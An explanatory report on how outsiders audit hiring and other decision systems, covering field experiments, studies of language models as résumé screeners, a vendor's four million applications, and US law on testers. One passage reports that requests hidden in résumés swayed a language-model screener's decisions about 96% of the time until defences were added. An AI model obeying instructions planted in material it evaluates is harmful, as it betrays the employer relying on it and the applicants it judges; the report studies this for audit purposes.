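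Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a video platform that secretly paid a third of its 1,000 creators 10 cents a view and the rest 1 cent. The regulator checked whether more popular creators earned more in over 80% of comparisons. The true figure was 77.6%, so the platform should have failed, but it could pass by using its API to report lower earnings for a fifth of the higher-paid creators. Calculating earnings from the views and payment rates on the website still gave 77.6%.

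Checking one creator this way means looking up all their videos, so a regulator with a limited number of queries has to divide them between measuring pay and looking for false answers. With about 200 queries, the simulated regulator could use 46% on the API alone and the rest on comparisons. This gave a 96% chance of finding at least one false answer, with a 10% margin of error on the main question. The chance is so high because the regulator needs to find only one. One creator in 15 (a fifth of a third) has a false figure, so checking 46 creators at random would find at least one about 96% of the time (1 − (14/15)⁴⁶).

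The simulation assumes that the website data are honest and that the regulator knows exactly how they relate to the API. Neither is certain in practice. Employers don't publish their hiring decisions on a page that a regulator could compare with their official answers, so the second source would have to be a field audit or the records of real applicants. A field audit can serve as that source only if the employer doesn't recognise it, and test applications are easier to recognise when they share a template or a block of phone numbers.

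### Explanations that fit the decision but not the reason

Some companies explain their decisions, but an outsider can't be sure that an explanation is true. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), Le Merrer and Trédan compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race but tells them they have the wrong shoes. A remote service can likewise use a forbidden input to make a decision, then find a rule that gives the same answer without that input and present that rule as the reason. Nothing the applicant can see contradicts a single explanation of this kind.

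One decision may contradict the explanation given for another. If a lender says it refused someone because they earned under $40,000, but approves someone who earned $35,000, the stated rule is false or incomplete. Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer would have little chance of spotting such a contradiction in practice. A company can make contradictions harder to find by giving a narrower reason, such as income under $40,000 combined with a short credit history.

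An auditor who controls the applications can look for contradictions more efficiently. After a refusal, they can apply again, changing only the suspected input and keeping every factor cited in the explanation the same. If the new application is approved, the explanation left something out, provided the decision wasn't random and the system hadn't changed. The auditor still has to guess which input to change.

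### Systems that change during an audit

A company may update its software during an audit. Auditors can keep the update from looking like discrimination by sending both versions of an application in random order throughout, but their result is then an average over two systems. If a postcode puts applicants at a 10-point disadvantage before the update and none afterwards, the audit may show a 5-point disadvantage, which neither system produced.

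Auditors can watch for system updates during an audit by sending the same reference application at regular intervals. A sudden change in its success rate suggests an update, and the auditor can then estimate effects separately for the periods before and after it. Each estimate will be less precise because it uses only part of the data.

The audit might also change a system that learns from experience. Invented applicants never turn up for interviews, so a tool that learns from which candidates recruiters hire could begin to give lower scores to real applicants who resemble them.

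A company might also pass an audit and change its model afterwards. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe a method by Yan and Zhang that picks the questions whose answers most restrict what the company can do later. If the company changes its model in a way that would alter the audit's conclusion, the new model should contradict an earlier answer. The method doesn't help if the company gave false answers during the audit.

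### Asking employers to rate invented candidates

Field audits depend on deceiving employers, which may make them suspicious of real applicants who resemble the fake ones. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, developed an alternative in which employers know that the candidates are fake. They tried it with companies that recruited students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each employer rated 40 fake résumés, which typically took half an hour, and in return received the résumés of ten real students who matched the preferences their ratings showed, so careless or dishonest ratings would have produced worse matches.

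The method also solves a problem with callbacks. An employer may ignore a strong candidate who seems unlikely to accept the job, which might explain why unemployed applicants often get more callbacks than employed ones in résumé audits. Kessler and colleagues asked employers to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted to hire each candidate and how likely the candidate was to accept. On average, employers were as interested in women and minority candidates as in others, but they thought white women were less likely than white men to accept an offer.

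The ratings are not hiring decisions, and Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that employers may not read invented résumés as carefully as real ones. The résumés also have to suit the employers. When the researchers tried to repeat the study at the University of Pittsburgh, many employers immediately ruled out candidates for having studied the wrong subject.

Asking recruiters to rate résumés in a researcher's survey can't reveal hidden automation, because the employer's screening software never receives those résumés. A recruiter might give a high rating to a candidate with a two-year career gap without knowing that a knock-out rule at their company rejects everyone with a gap of more than six months. To discover the rule, an auditor would have to send a similar application through the company's normal hiring system without revealing that it was a test.

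## What audits of hiring have found

The largest audit of US employers sent more than 83,000 invented applications through the ordinary hiring websites of 108 big companies. This method tests an employer's whole screening process but can't isolate the effect of any one part. Other researchers have given invented applications directly to language models in a laboratory, which shows how a model responds but leaves out the employer. One team has analysed a software vendor's records of real applicants, which show what the software recommended but not whom the employers then hired.

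### 83,000 applications to large companies

Kline and colleagues sent their applications between October 2019 and April 2021, with a break early in the pandemic. They chose entry-level jobs at Fortune 500 companies, up to 125 per company, each in a different US county. Spreading the jobs out averages out the differences between individual managers and leaves the patterns common to the whole company. Most jobs received eight applications, in four pairs sent a day or two apart. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

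Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names, so white applicants got about 9% more contacts. That is far below the 50% difference in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment. But the gap varied a great deal across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after allowing for chance. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

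Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied across companies even more than the racial gap, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If researchers had sent only one or two applications to each company, they would have found no gender gap and could easily have concluded that gender didn't matter.

The working paper also provides some evidence on whether employers were reacting to social class. If they were, some names should have done clearly better than others of the same race, but Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex.

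In 2024 Kline, Rose and Walters published the companies' names and, in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of them. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the work (2024), which has the same title, industry explains more than half of the variation in racial gaps between companies. Sellers of cars and car parts, such as AutoNation, had the largest gaps. The grades mislead less than 4% of the time on average, according to the summary. That rate is low for a ranking, but an error still matters to a company with the wrong grade.

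### Whether software read the names

Kline doubted that automation played a major part in these gaps, according to TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*. Employers responded to about a quarter of the applications, which suggested to him that people had reviewed many of them. He also thought it "extremely unlikely" that any automated screen used names to reject applicants. Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, a sociologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was less sure. He said algorithms might screen on names along with other variables correlated with them, and that employers were already using machine learning at the time. But he accepted that the bigger problem might be people making unmonitored decisions in decentralised companies.

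The response rate is weak evidence of whether software or a person screened the applications, because either could pass a quarter of applicants. The researchers assigned names at random, so nothing else in the applications was systematically related to race. The correlated variables Tomaskovic-Devey describes therefore can't explain the gap in this experiment, though they matter for real applicants. A program that ignored names could have rejected half the applicants and still treated both groups equally. If software caused the gap, it must have used the names or something it inferred from them.

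Of the 108 companies, 83 used a hiring website run by an outside supplier. The racial gap varied little from one supplier to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms probably don't explain the differences between companies. The working paper states that suppliers explain 0.1% of those differences. This looks like a units error, because the standard deviations it reports imply about 10%. That is still small, but the supplier doesn't reliably show how a company screens applicants, because two employers on the same platform can have different features switched on, as the dispute in *Mobley v. Workday* shows.

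Two other findings are easier to explain if people made the decisions. Companies that phoned applicants from only a few numbers, a sign of a central hiring office, had much smaller racial gaps. The gap also came mainly from voicemails, and a person probably left most of those, though software may have chosen whom to call.

Some employers required a personality test or other assessment, a common kind of screening whose effects the audit could not have detected. The researchers filled in the answers so that every applicant would pass, which was sensible for measuring the effect of names. The data also come from before employers widely used language models to read applications, so they are weak evidence of how such tools behave.

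### Larger gaps where judgment counts for more

*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* appeared in 2026 but uses applications from 2016 and 2017. The researchers sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements. In management jobs, Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below White men's. At those rates, a Black man has to apply for about seven management jobs to get as many callbacks as a White man gets from five. In office and administrative jobs, the gap was 1.7 points.

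The researchers explain the difference by how much discretion an evaluator has. They assume that employers judge minority applicants less accurately when they rely on impressions, but equally accurately when they rely on something they can verify, such as a certificate. To a first approximation:

callback gap = *K* × *E*

*E* is the share of the evaluation based on subjective judgment, and *K* measures how much that judgment disadvantages the group. If *K* were 6 points (an invented figure), the gap would be 4.8 points where judgment makes up 80% of the evaluation and 1.8 points where it makes up 30%.

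To test this, the researchers gave randomly chosen applicants extra credentials. In jobs with little discretion, an internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. The gap in those jobs was about 2 points, so both estimates are probably too high, though both are statistically significant. Neither credential narrowed the gap in jobs with a lot of discretion.

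The researchers assigned credentials at random but not jobs, and management differs from office work in many ways besides discretion. They inferred discretion from descriptions of each occupation's tasks and did not observe how any employer screened applicants. Smaller gaps where verifiable criteria count for more aren't evidence that software makes hiring fairer, because people can apply such criteria too. A rule that ignores names can still exclude more people from one group than another, and an experiment with randomly assigned names can't detect that.

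### Language models as résumé screeners

In a laboratory test, the researcher runs the model, so there is no doubt that the model made the decision. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district through a public records request. They used 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Eight language models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5.

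The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. In further tests on one model, GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. But they warn that the pattern may not hold for other jobs, and note that other studies have found differences in the opposite direction.

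Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of Kline's experiment with language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. They then asked fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, for a "yes" or "no" on whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

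The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues say this is larger than the gap in the field experiment, which they give as 1.6 points, but Kline's published figure is also 2.1. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. The other four showed no clear difference.

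Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their only older model is GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured minority candidates. The two teams may have used different versions of it. They also used different jobs, application materials and questions, any of which might have changed the direction of the bias.

### What repeated calls show

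In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) looked more closely at how the question affects the answer. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. They had four models evaluate each résumé 20 times, because answers can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

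Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications much better than yes-or-no decisions did. For a software engineering job, one model's average score was 72. It fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted every version every time. An outside auditor who saw only the shortlist would have concluded that the qualifications didn't matter.

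The order of the résumés also mattered. When the researchers asked for the better of two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time if it came first. An auditor who sends two applications to an employer doesn't control which one the software reads first. If the software compares applicants this way, a difference in their outcomes could come from their order.

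Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames, and found no significant difference overall. Yet individual scores sometimes differed greatly. With two qualifications missing from the résumé, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, while in other examples the difference was reversed. The researchers selected these examples afterwards from a large number of scores. If an auditor had sent only the Nadar and Duraisamy applications to an employer using that model with a cut-off of 60, the result would have looked like caste discrimination.

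### Why a model is only part of a hiring system

An auditor who learns which model an employer uses can't look up its bias in one of these studies, because the employer's instructions and cut-off also affect the result. For example, when Gaebler and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications, a cut-off of 5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants at higher rates than White ones, while a cut-off of 4 reversed this, though the sample was small and the differences were imprecise.

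The employer might also remove names before the model reads the application. A test that changes only names would then correctly find that names had no effect, but the model might still infer race or sex from the rest of the application. Removing names and pronouns from the Texas applications barely changed the differences in selection rates between groups, and Gaebler and colleagues could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left.

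Protections around the model also matter. Requests hidden in a résumé changed the decision about 96% of the time in the least protected version of the system that Roy and colleagues built. The rate fell below 6% when the system marked the résumé as material to evaluate and gave the model explicit rules about whose instructions to follow. They conclude that an audit should cover the complete system an employer has set up, including its rules, prompts and permissions. Outsiders can rarely do this. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani said in an interview for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) that researchers seldom have access to commercial hiring tools unless they buy them.

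### Four million applications from one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The team got access because the vendor, pymetrics, agreed to it. Pymetrics had no power to change or veto the research.

Applicants to these employers played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Pymetrics did not give the model applicants' names or race, and it tried to remove bias from every model it built.

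The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US regulators use. It treats a selection process as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion.

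Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and, after correcting for false discoveries, found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. The affected positions were popular, receiving 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed this stage.

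These results don't show that any employer broke the law, because an employer can sometimes justify a test that has an adverse impact. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and about 60% of applicants didn't give their race. The researchers also don't know how employers used the recommendations, but they think employers were very likely to reject anyone the software didn't recommend, because the average position received 2,404 applications. Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

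A correspondence test would probably have missed all of this. The models never received names, so changing a name could not have changed a recommendation. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for race, but says the study has no causal evidence for this.

### How pooling hid the disparities

Combining positions can make large gaps look small, partly because positions with no gap shrink the average. Employers without software weaken the average effect of a probe in the same way.

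The other depends on where people apply. In this invented example, both positions fail the four-fifths rule:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 500 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.90 |

The combined ratio passes because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the software recommended more people of both races. The 0.90 pools applications for two separate jobs, so it doesn't describe any decision an employer made.

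Gaps in opposite directions could also cancel out, which is roughly how Bana describes the actual pattern. But large gaps against White applicants were rare (only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on them), so dilution and the mix of applications probably account for much of the effect.

An outside auditor can make the same mistake by averaging over every employer that uses one vendor, because the average may hide a few badly biased models. Kline's experiment avoided this because it included enough applications to measure each company separately.

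### The same people rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also tracked individual applicants across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether this is more than bad luck, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. In that case, a person's chance of being rejected for every position is the product of the positions' rejection rates. If every position had the software's average rejection rate of about 42%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all four (0.42⁴), and fewer than one in 5,000 who applied to ten would be rejected for all ten. The researchers used each position's actual rate instead, and found that significantly more people were rejected for every position than independence would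 predict.

This is partly because Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reused them for the next application. In 42 cases, employers also shared the same model, so an applicant who failed at one was certain to fail at the other with the same results. But weak applicants also tend to be rejected everywhere, by people as well as by software, and the researchers had no measure of applicants' quality.

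They tried to address this by repeating the calculation with Kline's data, where rejections closely matched the independent prediction. They suggest that the extra rejections may therefore be specific to software from a single vendor. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's invented applicants were deliberately similar in quality, and Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as one person if they shared a name and a few other traits, even when the work histories differed. Employers therefore had almost no basis for agreeing on which applicants were stronger, and their decisions would have looked independent no matter who or what made them.

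In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. All 939 applicants who got results passed at least 52 of the models. But if people applied only to positions related to the ones they had really chosen, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, 10 would be enough.

### Whether outsiders could detect a shared vendor

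Two employers that use the same tool should reject many of the same people, so an auditor might try to infer a shared tool from overlapping rejections. If a shared model recommends half of all applicants, and a recruiter at each employer independently calls back 40% of those, each employer calls back 20% of applicants. Both call back the same person 8% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 4% if they had used unrelated tools. The correlation between their decisions is (0.08 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.25.

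Detecting a correlation ρ with 80% power takes roughly 7.85 ÷ ρ² applicants, so for a correlation of 0.25, about 126 invented people would each have to apply to both employers. This is feasible for large companies with many vacancies. Showing that the correlation comes from a shared tool is much harder. Two recruiters who both like graduates will also agree, and models from different vendors can reject the same people if they were trained on similar data. The auditor would need to compare the two employers with others that hire for similar jobs and are known to use different tools.

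The test can also miss a vendor that two employers share. Pymetrics trained most of its models for a particular client, and some of them gave different results for the same applicant. The invented applicants would also have to differ in something the tool measures. For pymetrics, they would have to play the games differently, because a better résumé would not change the score.

Correlated rejections are therefore better as a reason to investigate than as proof. An applicant can sometimes identify a shared vendor far more easily, by applying to two companies and landing on the same assessment platform both times. The applicant still won't know whether the companies share a model, or what either does with the score. In the interview with Smith, Bana said that job seekers will probably learn more than researchers about the tools employers use, because they go through the hiring steps at many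 firms.

### When people reproduce the software's choices

In all these settings, a recruiter may make the final choice, but the 528-person experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that this choice can still follow the software's bias, whichever group it favours. Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. For high-status jobs, the chance of choosing a mostly White shortlist fell from 49% to 25% when the simulated AI moderately favoured non-White candidates, and to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates.

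The tool influenced even participants who called its recommendations poor quality. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45% less likely to prefer White candidates. Taking a short test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make people choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

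Real recruiters may be more independent, because they have more at stake and can spend longer on a shortlist. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications to read shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants that software had ranked in the bottom half. The experiment also can't show that people are unbiased without software. Each participant made only one choice without recommendations, so there were too few of these choices to reliably detect a difference as small as the 2 points in Kline's audit.

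If recruiters do follow their tools this closely, an employer could truthfully say that a person made every decision, even though an audit would measure little more than the tool's recommendations. Also, if a company with a 2-point gap adopted one of the newer models that showed no gap in the laboratory, a second audit might find no gap even though its recruiters' views had not changed.

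## What United States law allows testers to do

No federal law bans field audits, and the government has paid for many of them, including HUD's housing study of 1977. The legal risk comes from what a tester does during the audit, such as lying to an employer, opening an account in an invented name or copying web pages with a program. Suing over the results raises separate problems.

### Lying to an employer or a landlord

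Lying is not in itself a crime in the US. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and a tester who invents an applicant and turns down every interview obtains neither. An employer could sue for fraud, but it would have to show that it relied on the lie and lost something as a result, and reading one more résumé takes very little time.

Courts have been reluctant to award large damages even when an applicant who lied took the job. In 1992 two ABC television reporters used false résumés to get work at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled food. A jury awarded the company about $5.5 million. In 1999 an appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and left Food Lion with $2, for the reporters' trespass and breach of their duty of loyalty as employees.

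A separate statute makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something material, which could cover an invented application for a federal job. The large résumé audits avoid this risk by testing private companies. Using a real person's Social Security number could also be a crime.

### Lying to a lender

Section 1014 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in order to influence a federally insured bank, or certain other lenders, on a loan application. The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The statute has no exception for researchers or for people who never intend to take the money. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Wells* (1997) that prosecutors don't have to prove the lie was material.

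In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the court held that the section covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. A volunteer who gives a bank their true details without disclosing the test may therefore not violate it, though other fraud laws could still apply. The ruling does not protect an auditor who invents an income or an employer.

Auditors of credit therefore tend to stop before the application. For *Discrimination in mortgage lending* (2016), Hanson and colleagues emailed loan officers to ask about mortgages, using names that suggested different races. A Black name reduced the chance of a reply about as much as having a credit score 71 points lower. But this measures whether loan officers answer emails, while software usually assesses borrowers after they formally apply. Inventing details on a formal application carries the most legal risk for the auditor.

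The law is less clear on online price quotes, like those the Student Borrower Protection Center requested from Upstart. Many lending platforms arrange loans through insured banks, so an auditor would need legal advice on whether they may request quotes for invented borrowers. Invented borrowers also have no credit history, and no two real volunteers have the same one. One solution might be to recruit people with degrees from two colleges, who could truthfully name a different college in each request, if the form allows it.

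### Opening an account in an invented name

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Many websites forbid false accounts in their terms of service. If breaking those terms removed a user's authorization, using a sock puppet on such a site could be a federal crime. Christian Sandvig raised this concern in the 2014 paper on auditing algorithms, and in 2016 he and other researchers sued the government to settle the question.

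By 2020 only Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove's claim remained. They had worked on the study of Amazon sellers' prices, and now planned to post fictitious job seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that this would not violate the CFAA. The law applies to someone who bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password check. A researcher who registers an account and logs in with its password does not bypass one. Bates added that terms of service are long and change often, and that enforcing them through criminal law risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

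The ruling has limits. Bates dismissed the case as moot once he had decided that the plans were legal, and the ACLU of D.C. cautions on its *Sandvig v. Barr* page that the decision was "just one judge's opinion". He also did not decide whether a website can withdraw a user's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, or whether using false or borrowed business credentials breaks the law. The question about credentials matters for hiring audits because a site may require proof that an employer exists before giving access to its private pages. Wilson had once used borrowed business information to authenticate himself on CareerBuilder.

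The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA the following year. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* explains that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so his improper reason for the search did not make it a violation. Reason's *Supreme Court Places Limits on What Actions Violate Federal Hacking Law* reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, warned that the government's reading of the law could make it a crime to use a fake name on Facebook.

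The law professor Orin Kerr describes the test as "gates up or down". The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that the court did not settle whether a gate has to be technical, like a password. The digital rights group EFF thinks most of the opinion suggests it does, but a prosecutor could still argue that a written rule is enough.

A Justice Department policy from May 2022 makes such a prosecution unlikely. Under the policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, against their terms, is not enough by itself for a federal charge. That covers much of what auditors do. The policy also tells federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but it defines this as testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws, so an audit for bias doesn't qualify. The department can change the policy at any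 time, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue.

Maatman, Oxyer and Waldera, lawyers for employers writing for Seyfarth, called the Sandvig ruling an important warning to watch for testers and the discrimination claims that might follow.

### Collecting pages with a program

Public web pages are open to anyone. hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles until LinkedIn told it to stop and blocked it. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit left in place an order that prevented LinkedIn from blocking the company while the case continued. The court found "serious questions" about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applied, even after LinkedIn had revoked access, according to Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision*. This finding is preliminary and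 comes from one regional court of appeals.

Farella Braun + Martel's *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed* points out that the hiQ ruling doesn't protect people who scrape pages behind a password, and that companies can still sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. At the end of 2022, months after the ruling, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment for breaking LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who used fake accounts. A sock puppet audit may well involve both scraping and fake accounts.

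hiQ was a business, however, and a company that sues for breach of contract has to show a loss the law will compensate. X, formerly Twitter, had trouble doing so when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on social media. CCDH had used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and later restored. It estimated that the accounts would earn the platform up to $19 million a year in advertising. X said that CCDH had broken its ban on scraping, and claimed tens of millions of dollars for advertisers who left.

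Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (CCDH) in 2024. California law limits contract damages to losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract, and when CCDH accepted the terms in 2019, it could not have known that Elon Musk would buy Twitter and bring back banned accounts. Breyer also found that the advertisers had reacted to CCDH's report, not to the scraping. The First Amendment prevents a company from using a contract claim to recover for damage to its reputation while avoiding the stricter requirements of a defamation suit. The appeals court had refused Food Lion damages for lost sales on the same ground.

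The CCDH ruling may not protect every audit. Breyer distinguished CCDH's small collection from large-scale commercial scraping that can slow a website down. He also discussed a case in which activists infiltrated Planned Parenthood conferences and secretly filmed staff. Planned Parenthood recovered the cost of extra security because it would have needed that security even if nobody had published the videos. A platform that spends money removing an auditor's fake accounts might make a similar argument, but it would still have to show that the cost was foreseeable.

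X also sued under the CFAA because CCDH had used another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a service that analyses posts. Breyer rejected this claim because X had shown no technological harm, such as corrupted files. He did not decide whether CCDH had permission to use the login, so the ruling does not establish that testers may use borrowed logins.

X appealed, arguing that the case concerns data security and not criticism of the company (MediaPost, *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule (Knight Institute, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*). The judges appeared sceptical of X's claims (Law360, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). In 2024, a different judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which scrapes public posts and sells them. He thought that enforcing X's terms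 would in effect give the company copyright over its users' work, but he allowed X to ask to amend its complaint (Courthouse News).

CCDH has been in court for more than three years, so even an auditor who is winning may need a lot of money for lawyers. Breyer's order cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that they had cancelled, delayed or redirected more than 100 studies of X. Over half of those interviewed mentioned a fear of being sued. X had also ended free access to its data in 2023, so lawsuits can't account for all the lost research.

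### Closing the auditor's account

A company can also stop an audit without going to court. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that sent the researchers the ads they saw and information on how advertisers had targeted them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is Eager to be the Arbiter of Truth About Itself*, the company said it did so to stop unauthorized scraping and protect privacy, in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

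Edelson and McCoy replied in *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts* that they collected identifying information only about advertisers. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau rebuked Facebook for using the order to justify disabling their accounts, according to the Knight Institute, which represented the two researchers.

The rebuke did not require Facebook to restore the accounts, and no court ruled on the dispute. The Markup found it strange that Facebook had left the browser extension working. The volunteers could keep sending ads, but the researchers could no longer use Facebook's public research tools, which they needed for the other half of their data.

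Suing over a closed account is difficult. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the court treated the cancellation as a publisher's decision, which Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects. Bans can also distort an audit that continues. If a platform removes the less convincing sock puppets, and most of those share one trait, the remaining accounts are no longer comparable.

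### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Consumer Reports' *New Paper* recommends safe harbours for good-faith auditors in some cases, along with changes to the CFAA, contract law and copyright law. In 2022, the Knight Institute proposed a statute to protect journalists and researchers who scrape public information, collect data from volunteers or open research accounts, if they take care to protect users' privacy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts would have helped the NYU researchers more than the promise not to sue. But a promise from the developer of a language model would not bind an employer that uses the model to screen applicants.

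Companies object on grounds of privacy and abuse. X told Breyer that people expect to be able to change or delete their posts, which they can't do once someone has copied them. He gave this argument little weight for public posts that ten prominent users had broadcast to a large audience. The objection is stronger when researchers collect what a volunteer's friends post privately. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic whose personality quiz gathered data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it.

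The worry about abuse is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. LinkedIn blocks about 95 million automated attempts to collect data every day, a figure from the hiQ case, and most of those probably have nothing to do with the public interest. A law could require auditors to register, limit how fast they collect pages and delete personal details. But if they had to register with the company they were testing, it would know whose accounts to treat well. Registering with a university or a regulator would avoid this. (The European Union already gives some researchers a right to data from the largest platforms.)

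### Suing on the result

In 1978 a company that ran apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia, told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no apartments available, but told Kent Willis, a white tester, that it did. Neither tester wanted an apartment. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling anyone, because of race, that an available home is unavailable. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue, even though she may have expected a lie, because the Act gave her a right to truthful information. Willis had no claim as a tester because the company had told him the truth. The fair housing group they worked for could also sue if the company's conduct had impaired its counselling and referral services.

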